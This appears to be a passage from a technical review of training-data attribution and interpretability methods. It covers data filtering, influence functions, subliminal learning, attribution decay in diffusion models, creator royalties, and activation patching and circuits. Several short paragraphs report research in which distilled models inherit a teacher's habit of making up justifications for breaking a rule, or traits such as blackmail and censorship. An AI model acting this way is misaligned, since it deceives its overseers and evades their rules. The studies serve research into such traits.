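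The vector filter, which needed the least compute of the methods tested, worked best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent is toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. The toxic conversations in such a dataset are probably easy to recognize, so the slower methods had little to add.

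### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

Half of the data in the emergent misalignment tests was harmful by design. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on ordinary fine-tuning data, with much less success. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For each of four models with one to seven billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the model's responses to 300 such questions.

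They then took the 2.5 percent of examples expected to encourage abstention most ("helpful") and the 2.5 percent expected to discourage it most ("harmful"). They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses to abstain or answer while keeping the instructions. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and compared the result with that of making the same change to randomly chosen examples.

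Deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight by other amounts did not help. Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects in the intended direction, and these were usually larger than the effects of rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives HarmBench scores for a model with seven billion parameters, and higher scores mean a safer model. With unmodified data, the score was 0.841.

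| Change to the examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

The influence scores did not predict the results well. Deleting the "helpful" examples should have lowered the score and deleting the "harmful" ones should have raised it, but both deletions gave the same score. Doubling the weights had the opposite of the predicted effect in both cases. The differences are small enough to be noise, but that also counts against trying to control a model by deleting or upweighting a few examples.

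Rewriting the "helpful" examples to comply did far more damage than rewriting random ones, so the scores did identify examples where a change would matter. On another test of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage (0.346, compared with 0.334). As a side effect, changing the "helpful" examples into refusals lowered the model's score from 0.516 to 0.252 on a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

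Luo and colleagues point out that the influence formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, not its content, so rewriting examples does not test it. Deleting and upweighting examples do test it, and the scores did poorly on both. One likely reason is that the model may learn much the same thing from the other 97.5 percent of the data. Kowal and colleagues made much larger changes, discarding up to 95 percent of the OpenAssistant data.

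### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Most of these tests assume that someone could recognize the responsible text by reading it. This can fail in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, because the student may acquire traits of the teacher that do not appear in those outputs.

The best-known form of this is subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes text that has nothing to do with owls, and a student model fine-tuned on that text comes to prefer owls too. An attribution method that looks for training text about owls would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found in two open models that a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, accounts for most of subliminal learning's effect. The student therefore learns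 roughly a constant shift in its activations.

Distillation can also transfer more serious traits than a favourite animal. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, November 2026) describes a teacher model that favoured gambles and sometimes made up justifications for choosing them when a rule required the safe option. Student models trained on its responses also learned to rationalize breaking the rule. This could happen even when every dilemma in the training data allowed either choice, so that no response broke a rule.

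Student models do not always inherit their teacher's traits, so a developer cannot infer a student's traits from the teacher's alone. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained students on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched control questions. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American base model. The study covers only one teacher and one subject, and it comes from a company that sells models of this kind.

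*GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also from November 2026, aims to find the data responsible in such cases. The paper notes that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text. The task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole dataset. The paper describes earlier distillation experiments in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another. Such traits could still transfer after the experimenters had filtered out the documents that obviously displayed them.

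Rosser and colleagues used pairs of datasets, one from a teacher with a planted trait and one from a clean teacher. They therefore knew which data carried the trait, even though someone reading the data might not be able to tell. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without a prior description of it. A developer with an ordinary distillation dataset would rarely have a clean version to check the result against.

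## Outputs that depend on no single training source

When many training sources teach a model the same thing, removing any one of them may not change its output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that the more images an image generator had trained on, the less its pictures depended on any single image, person or artist in the training data. They call this attribution decay. Attribution decay is a serious problem for plans to pay artists for their part in each generated picture, but it does not show that the artists contributed nothing.

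### The diffusion ensemble

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, it predicts what the clean picture looks like and removes some of the noise. A diffusion ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained diffusion models at every step.

Each model in the ensemble trains on a different slice of the data, so only some of the models train on any given source. A source can be one image, all the images of one person, or all the work of one artist. To remove a source, Dai and Gifford switch off every model that trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest, without retraining.

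The slices have to be chosen so that removing one source never removes another. Dai and Gifford give each source a different code of ones and zeros, with the same number of ones in every code. The first model trains on the sources with a one in first place, the second on those with a one in second place, and so on. Four models allow six codes with two ones: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Only models 1 and 2 train on the source with code 1100, so removing it means dropping those two models. Each of the other five sources has a one in third or fourth place, so at least one remaining model has trained on it. The number of codes grows quickly with the number of models. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier study, usually uses 22 models, which allow up to 705,432 codes.

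Removing a source also shrinks the ensemble, by half in the four-model example. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, point out that this leaves it smaller than an ensemble retrained without the source. Having fewer models can itself change the generated image, which would make sources look more important than they are. The smaller ensemble is therefore unlikely to explain the small effects that Dai and Gifford found.

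### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford generated each picture with the full ensemble, then again with each source removed in turn, keeping the prompt and the random noise the same. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any of these removals made:

radius(y) = the maximum over i of distance(y, yᵢ)

where y is the original picture and yᵢ is the version generated without source i. For one picture from an ensemble trained on the work of 744 artists, this meant generating 744 alternatives.

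The main experiment used 24 ensembles and seven public image collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity faces and paintings. The training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images. A source was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, a person in six and an artist in two. Dai and Gifford measured distance by comparing pixels and by using the image model OpenCLIP to compare what the pictures depict.

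The mean radius followed an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in the training set divides the radius by about the same factor. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for semantic distance. Training set size therefore predicts less accurately whether a picture's content depends on one source than whether its pixels do. The radius also fell as the training set grew when Dai and Gifford looked separately at images, people and artists.

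They then tested three other explanations:

- **The ensemble might cause the effect.** They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on digits, covering every possible removal of one image from sets of 256 and 1,024. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
- **One source is a smaller share of a larger dataset.** They divided the digits at random into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share stayed fixed. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.
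- **Models had seen each image more often when the training set was small.** They trained ensembles on 10,627 and 162,770 faces for the same number of passes through the data, and the radius was smaller for the larger set.

The second check is weaker than it looks because its groups are random and grow with the dataset. Each of the 96 groups has two or three digits when the dataset has 256 images, and about 85 when it has 8,192. Large random groups resemble one another more than small ones do, so they are easier to replace. An artist's collected work is not a random group and may stay distinctive however large the dataset gets.

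The first check covers ordinary models only up to 1,024 images, so the evidence for larger datasets comes from ensembles. In 2024, Dai and Gifford compared removing sources from an ensemble with retraining without them, using sets of 384 images. For each picture, they listed the eight sources whose removal changed it most and the eight that looked most like it. The two lists shared at least one source for 272 of 1,024 pictures with ensembles and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The similar rates are reassuring, but the two methods could still pick out different sources.

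A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixels can take any value, because there are always tiny variations. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated samples, 14 (about 0.4 percent) stayed identical whichever training image they removed. This proves that such samples exist, but they were rare. The claim that outputs are "often" unattributable depends on ignoring small changes, and people may disagree about how small a change must be to ignore.

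### When the closest match is not the cause

People often try to trace a generated picture by finding the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the source of the closest match and generating the picture again. If the new picture still matches the removed source best, the original attribution was wrong, because the model that made the new picture was not trained on that source.

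Matches can also change for unrelated reasons, so they corrected for this by removing a random source as a comparison. The false attribution rate is

(share of matches that survive removing the matched source) / (share that survive removing a random source)

If 60 percent survive the first removal and 80 percent the second, the rate is 75 percent. The rate rose with the size of the training set. For an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one picture was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting, and removing Robert Campin's work changed the picture substantially. For an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left it largely the same. Finding the closest match therefore doesn't show whether a picture depends on that artist's work, and keyword search has the same weakness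 for text.

### From "no single source" to "no source"

In MIT's announcement of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data does not change the output, that piece did not affect it. If this holds for every piece in turn, Dai says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. Gifford goes further and describes the models as creative, producing new work instead of copying their training data.

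Dai's argument assumes that a source contributes only if it is necessary. That assumption fails for the two redundant documents that give a bridge's opening year, and it also fails for larger groups of sources. Suppose 100 artists have painted harbours at dusk, and a model can learn to paint one from the work of any ten of them. Each artist has a leave-one-out effect of zero, since the model loses the ability only when at least 91 artists are removed. Each still has a Shapley value of 1/100, because in a random order each is equally likely to be the tenth.

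Contributions can also be real but small. The average height of 100,000 people is calculated entirely from their heights, yet removing one person barely changes it.

The paper makes a more cautious claim than the announcement. Dai and Gifford say their findings do not rule out attributing a picture to a larger part of the training data, and they note that one could always attribute it to the whole set. They suggest that decay happens because the features a model needs are repeated throughout the data. If so, the sources matter but are interchangeable. Removing duplicates, which developers usually do to reduce copying, could then also make outputs easier to attribute.

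The distinction matters in court. Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could use unattributability to dispute "access", one of the things a copyright owner has to establish. They also propose generating pictures until one has a low enough radius. But each of their alternative models leaves out only one artist, so a low radius shows that the company could have made nearly the same picture after leaving out any one artist, not after leaving out all of them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell quoted by MIT, concludes more modestly that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

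### Commercial image models and text

Commercial image models train on up to about a billion images, over 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble in the study was trained on. If the power law holds at that scale, a typical picture from such a model depends very little on any one image. This is plausible because larger collections usually contain more near-substitutes for each image.

Averages can hide exceptions, however. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on about a billion images produced near copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. A user can also ask for something that only one source supplies, such as a little-known character. The study's test with text prompts used photographs of faces, so it provides little evidence about requests of this kind. Ensembles may also copy less than ordinary models do, because they average the output of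 a model that has memorized an image with the output of others that were not trained on it.

Whether language models show the same decay is an open question. Dai and Gifford think it likely because the redundancy is in the data rather than the model. The Wikipedia experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since the model trained without the matching sentences still got most of the facts right. But it no longer got the rest right, and a model's knowledge of a fact stated in only one document could depend entirely on that document.

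### Removing whole groups

If single sources are too small to matter, one can remove larger groups. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate how a picture depends on a whole class of images or artistic style. Instead of retraining without each group, they start from the full model and fine-tune it to "unlearn" one group while keeping its predictions on the rest. The score for group k is

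score = ELBO(picture, full model) − ELBO(picture, model with k unlearned)

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives to the picture. A positive score therefore suggests that the group made the picture more likely.

On CIFAR-10, GUDA and retraining agreed on which of the ten classes was most influential for 72.7 percent of pictures. Choosing the most similar class agreed with retraining for 66.2 percent. GUDA took about two hours, while retraining took 208 hours. In a test using the image generator Stable Diffusion and 16 artistic styles, GUDA agreed with retraining 45.6 percent of the time, and choosing by similarity agreed 33.8 percent of the time.

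A payment scheme could use GUDA to direct a share of the money to a style, but GUDA would often choose the wrong one. Its ranking of all 16 styles had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ranking from retraining. It also does not show how to divide the money among artists within a style, and it can miss styles that are redundant with each other.

### Building a model so that sources can be removed

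In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata and colleagues avoid estimation by changing how they build the model. They keep a base model frozen and train a separate LoRA adapter on each source. To generate a picture, they add the adapters to the base model with different weights:

θ = θ₀ + the sum of w(g) × Δ(g) over every source g

Here θ₀ is the base model, Δ(g) is the adapter for source g, and w(g) is that adapter's weight, which depends on the prompt. Removing a source means leaving out its adapter and recalculating the weights.

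The result is exact only if the weights contain no trace of the removed source. Each source therefore has its own relevance score, based on its own captions and some fixed reference text, and a formula chosen in advance turns the scores into weights. A router trained on all the sources would not meet this condition. In all 72 removals for each of seven versions of the method, the recombined model was bit-for-bit identical to one built without the source.

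Murata and colleagues tested the method with four artificial artists and five invented characters. When a prompt called for a named character in a subject that some of the artists had painted, the best version of the method got both the character and a suitable style right in 64 percent of pictures. A single adapter trained on all the data did so in 21 percent. Removing a character's adapter removed the character every time, which shows that a picture can depend heavily on one source when nothing else can replace it.

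They then added near-duplicates of two characters. With all the sources present, the right character appeared in 75 percent of pictures. Removing either source in a near-duplicate pair left the rate at 73 or 76 percent, and removing both reduced it to zero. Dai and Gifford's test would have indicated that neither source mattered.

This design is well suited to calculating contributors' payments, because a platform can compute Shapley values from every combination of sources without retraining. But credit also depends on the platform's weighting formula. When two artists covered the same subject, equal weights gave them equal credit on average, while a formula that favoured the closer match gave that artist more credit, even though the training data was the same. A contract would therefore need to specify the formula in advance. The method also requires separate adapters from the start, and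 it cannot assign credit to anyone whose work went into the base model.

### Credit and payment

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023), in *Diffusing the Creator*, argue that a collective creates an AI-generated picture, and that its members deserve different degrees of credit. The collective can include users, developers, producers of training data and the AI system itself. They judge each member's credit by several criteria, including originality, control, effort, how directly the member contributed, and non-redundancy, which depends on what the output would have looked like without the contribution. No single criterion is necessary or sufficient.

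On Khosrowi and colleagues' account, an assistant who spends hundreds of hours handing a painter brushes may deserve some credit even though anyone could have done it. The producers of training data are highly relevant as a group, but their individual relevance varies, from someone who posted a photo of grass to an artist with a rare subject. The account supports paying the group but provides no formula for turning credit into individual payments.

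*Computational Copyright* (2023) favours royalties based on how much each creator's data contributed to the outputs, because a one-time licence provides no recurring, proportional income. Attribution decay makes the choice of measure important. If a company paid each artist by leave-one-out effect, adding more interchangeable artists could reduce the total bill towards zero. Shapley values avoid this because they add up to the full value of the artists' combined contribution, however interchangeable the artists are. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) estimates Shapley values for contributors to image generators over a collection of outputs, which suits monthly payments better than a separate calculation for each picture.

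Another option is to pay separately for different kinds of influence. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the attribution scores of music generators into three parts. The global part is a clip's average score over all outputs, the group part is what the clip adds for a cluster of similar outputs, and the specific part is what remains for one output. The first two were non-negligible for every model and method tested, so a royalty based on the raw score would partly reward the same clips whatever the user generated. A scheme could pay for the global part from a general fund and keep royalties for the specific part.

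Royalties also need accurate scores. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues and retrained it without each one. They then compared the measured effects with the scores from two attribution methods. In their model, the best royalty rate is

rate = informativeness / risk aversion

where informativeness is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the score rises by one unit. With the median signal-to-noise ratio they measured, about 0.05, a creator with a risk aversion of 2 would get a royalty of roughly 2 percent of the revenue attributed to the catalogue, and the rest as a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. The two methods ranked artists about equally well but gave scores on scales that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

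The formula assumes that someone, such as a regulator, wants creators' pay to depend on their contribution. In this model, a platform that only maximized profit would always choose a fixed fee, because creators would want extra money for the risk of a royalty. A fixed fee also removes the incentive to influence the scores. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that paying by attribution score can reward AI companies for paying authors less.

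## Ablation and patching inside a network

The internal parts of a network are easier to remove than training data, because removing them requires no retraining. An engineer can switch off one neuron, run the same prompt again and see what changes. Interpreting the result is harder, because it depends on what value replaces the neuron's output and on how the rest of the network responds.

Most of this research is on transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. Heads and MLPs read the stream and add their outputs to it, so each one can affect everything that comes later. At the end, the model turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next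 token.

A standard test prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They usually measure the margin, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The usual ways to ablate a component are to overwrite its output with zero (zero ablation), with its average over other prompts (mean ablation) or with its output on one other prompt (resample ablation). The rest of the model then runs normally.

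Suppose a neuron's output is 2.6 on a question about France and averages 2.5 on questions about other countries. Zero ablation changes the neuron's output by 2.6, but mean ablation changes it by 0.1. If later layers rely on that output being roughly constant, zero ablation will do a lot of damage even though the neuron carries almost no information about France.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that had large effects on ten questions about capital cities when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24 percent. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' outputs with their outputs on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The outputs had a typical size of 2.53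 and typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12.

The model depends on these neurons staying near their normal level. But the experiment gives no evidence that they store knowledge of capitals, and comparing them with random neurons could not have shown whether they do.

### The three runs of activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a prompt chosen to differ in one specific way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

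1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the engineer saves every component's activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt without the relevant information. For IOI, this could be "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".
3. In the patched run, the engineer repeats one of these runs but copies in a single component's activation from the other. Everything after that component runs as usual.

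Suppose the margin is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the margin to −1, the patch has restored 2 of the 6 points, or a third of the effect.

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two heads form an OR gate, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one changes nothing.

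The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which components patching can identify. Both IOI prompts should be completed with a name, so a head that only detects that a name should come next has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching that head has little effect, even though it may be necessary for the correct answer.

Engineers can apply the same procedure to anything whose output the rest of the system reads, including an adapter or an expert.

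### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Patching takes one run per component per prompt. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and the models tested in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Testing every neuron on a thousand prompts would take hundreds of millions of runs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let a be a component's activation in one run and a + δ its activation in the other, and let M(a) be the margin as a function of that activation, with the rest of the first run's context fixed. The true effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). If the margin changed in a straight line, this would equal

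∇M(a) · δ

which is the gradient times the difference in activation. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score the whole network. Influence functions use the same kind of straight-line estimate for training data.

The attribution patching estimate fails when the margin curves. Suppose M(a) = a/(1 + a), which rises quickly and then levels off, and the patch moves a from 0 to 3. The true effect is M(3) − M(0) = 0.75. The slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 1 × 3 = 3.

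Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. With ten evenly spaced points, the average slope in the example is about 0.248 and the estimate is 0.74. However, each component needs its own set of backward passes. Circuit researchers often use a faster version called EAP-IG, which moves the whole input from corrupted to clean in steps and scores every component at each step.

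Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for the curvature directly. Their estimate is

∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is now the Hessian of the margin with respect to the activation. One extra backward pass gives Hδ.

The correction works well for small patches. When a moves from 0 to 0.1 in the example, the correction changes the estimate from 0.1 to 0.09, close to the true effect of 0.0909. But when a moves from 0 to 3, the correction subtracts 9 and gives −6, which is much worse than the uncorrected estimate. Zhang and Wang therefore split large patches into steps and apply the correction at each one. Five steps give an estimate of 0.58 in the example.

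They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects in each test, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
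| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama. Where both were feasible, the five-step correction was about as accurate as integrated gradients for the same number of backward passes. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. No method did well on facts, where errors of 32 to 64 percent remained even after five steps.

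Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. A component's own curvature was almost uncorrelated with curvature across the whole network, and adjusting the estimates for it made them far worse. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it to 12th.

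The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also helps identify doubtful scores. On GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged this way gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the compute. An engineer can therefore screen the network with attribution patching, correct the doubtful scores, and run actual patching only on a short list of components.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

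A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on a task. The automated method ACDC finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and repeatedly removing the connections that affect the output least when patched. Researchers then test whether the circuit can still do the task when they ablate everything else, and whether ablating the circuit stops the model from doing it.

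A circuit can pass these tests without being specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and IOI, in five models. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. The circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP blocks. If a model can't add after its "addition circuit" is removed, the reason may only be that it needs those parts for everything.

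Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4 percent of the circuit for a single example. For heads and MLP blocks, the share was 78 to 89 percent, depending on the method.

An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features affect one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, builds the graph from a replacement model, in which a more interpretable network called a transcoder replaces the MLPs. Researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from the same inputs. Only a few of its features are active at a time, and each ideally represents one recognizable concept.

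The method then fixes the attention patterns and the normalization (the rescaling of the stream before each component) at their values for this prompt. What remains between one feature and the next is linear, so contributions add up exactly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of a source s to a target t as

contribution = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

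If a feature for the Eiffel Tower has an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature for France is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the France feature's input. The graph has a node for each input token, active feature and output logit. Researchers remove the weakest connections to make the graph readable.

The transcoder never copies the MLPs perfectly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, adds error nodes for what the transcoder misses, and a path that runs through an error node is unexplained. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output. A path in the graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original model.

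Transcoders may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits about as sparse as learned features do, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. Someone still has to work out what each node means, usually by reading examples that activate it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step by grouping features with similar causes and effects and having a language model describe each group. It found groups responsible for harmful advice in a jailbroken Llama model.

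### Self-repair

In GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, three attention heads called name movers write "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

Researchers call this self-repair. Another example is the Hydra effect, found in 2023, in which later layers of a language model compensate when an attention layer is ablated. Self-repair makes ablation underestimate the importance of both the name movers and their backups, because other heads compensate when the name movers are ablated, and the backups do little while the name movers are working.

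Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating components together. Given a set of primary components, their method, conditional co-ablation, scores each other component as follows:

1. Ablate the component in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the component as well, and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first change from the second.

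A backup that takes over when the main component is missing gets a high score, because ablating it matters only in the second step. A component whose ablation matters equally in both steps gets zero. Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be distinguished from irrelevant components by measuring each one only in the intact model.

On the IOI circuit, the method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced the figure to about 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing. With the name movers removed, holding the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs stopped those eight from compensating and lowered the margin by a further 0.90.

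The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Across 12 tests on several mechanisms, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the engineer to already know the primary components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the apparent repair after a primary component fails comes from a graded response already present in the intact model, rather than from a backup that switches on. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer.

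Ahmad and colleagues moved the core neurons' activations gradually from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ. It is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 halfway and −1 after a full swap. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer at each dose, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

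contribution = baseline + γλ

When γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core neurons' signal. For example, a counterweight with a baseline of −0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −2 to the answer's support in the unmodified model and −0.5 when the core signal is gone. Ablating the core raises the counterweight's contribution by 1.5 points because there is no longer a core signal to oppose, though an engineer might mistake this increase for repair.

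Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. A backup that switched on would have given a flat line and then a jump. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, all as counterweights.

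This account also helps explain why ablation methods disagree. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0, while setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, far past a full swap. Zero ablation here therefore does much more than remove the neuron's information.

The main experiments cover one task and one position in the text, and the relationship is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. Three of the ten IOI heads did not fit, so some repair may work differently. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grew as more of the name movers were removed, which is compatible with a graded response. In either case, the effect of ablating a component combines the loss of its own contribution with changes in what later components do.

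### Sufficient under patching, unnecessary under ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree even when nothing compensates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves this for an idealized network in which the contributions of several components, called carriers, simply add up. Suppose a carrier contributes c(A) on input A and c(B) on input B. On input B,

- patching in its value from input A changes the total by c(A) − c(B), and
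- ablating it changes the total by −c(B).

Suppose there are two carriers, and the model answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative.

| Run | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Input B, carrier 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Input B, carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

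The answer on input B changes only if the total shifts by more than 1. Patching carrier 1 shifts the total by 1.5, which changes the answer, but ablating it shifts the total by only 0.5, which does not. The same is true of carrier 2. An engineer who only patched would conclude that each carrier controls the answer, while one who only ablated would conclude that the model needs neither.

Carrier 2 contributes −0.5 whether or not carrier 1 is present, so the ablation result reflects redundancy, though it looks like self-repair. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to measure whether ablating one component changes the other components' outputs. In a real network it usually does, at least a little, because later components take earlier ones' outputs as input, so the formulas are only approximate there.

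### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Makou and colleagues tested whether a task has only one circuit, as researchers often imply by writing about "the" circuit for a task. In their simple copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and must continue with D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits.

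The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but a circuit found with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of token also produced different circuits, so the differences may not mean that the models copy common and rare tokens in different ways.

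Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. The tests could still have missed small differences or differences between features inside a component.

Many studies evaluate a circuit with every outgoing connection from its components kept, including connections the search had rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The circuit found also depends on the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average overlap of 0.23 between circuits found for the same task by two attribution methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits found for two different tasks by the same method had an overlap of 0.56.

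Small groups of neurons can also be interchangeable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested how many neurons such a change requires in three smaller models, using questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") for 28 of 32 questions, while patching random neurons never did.

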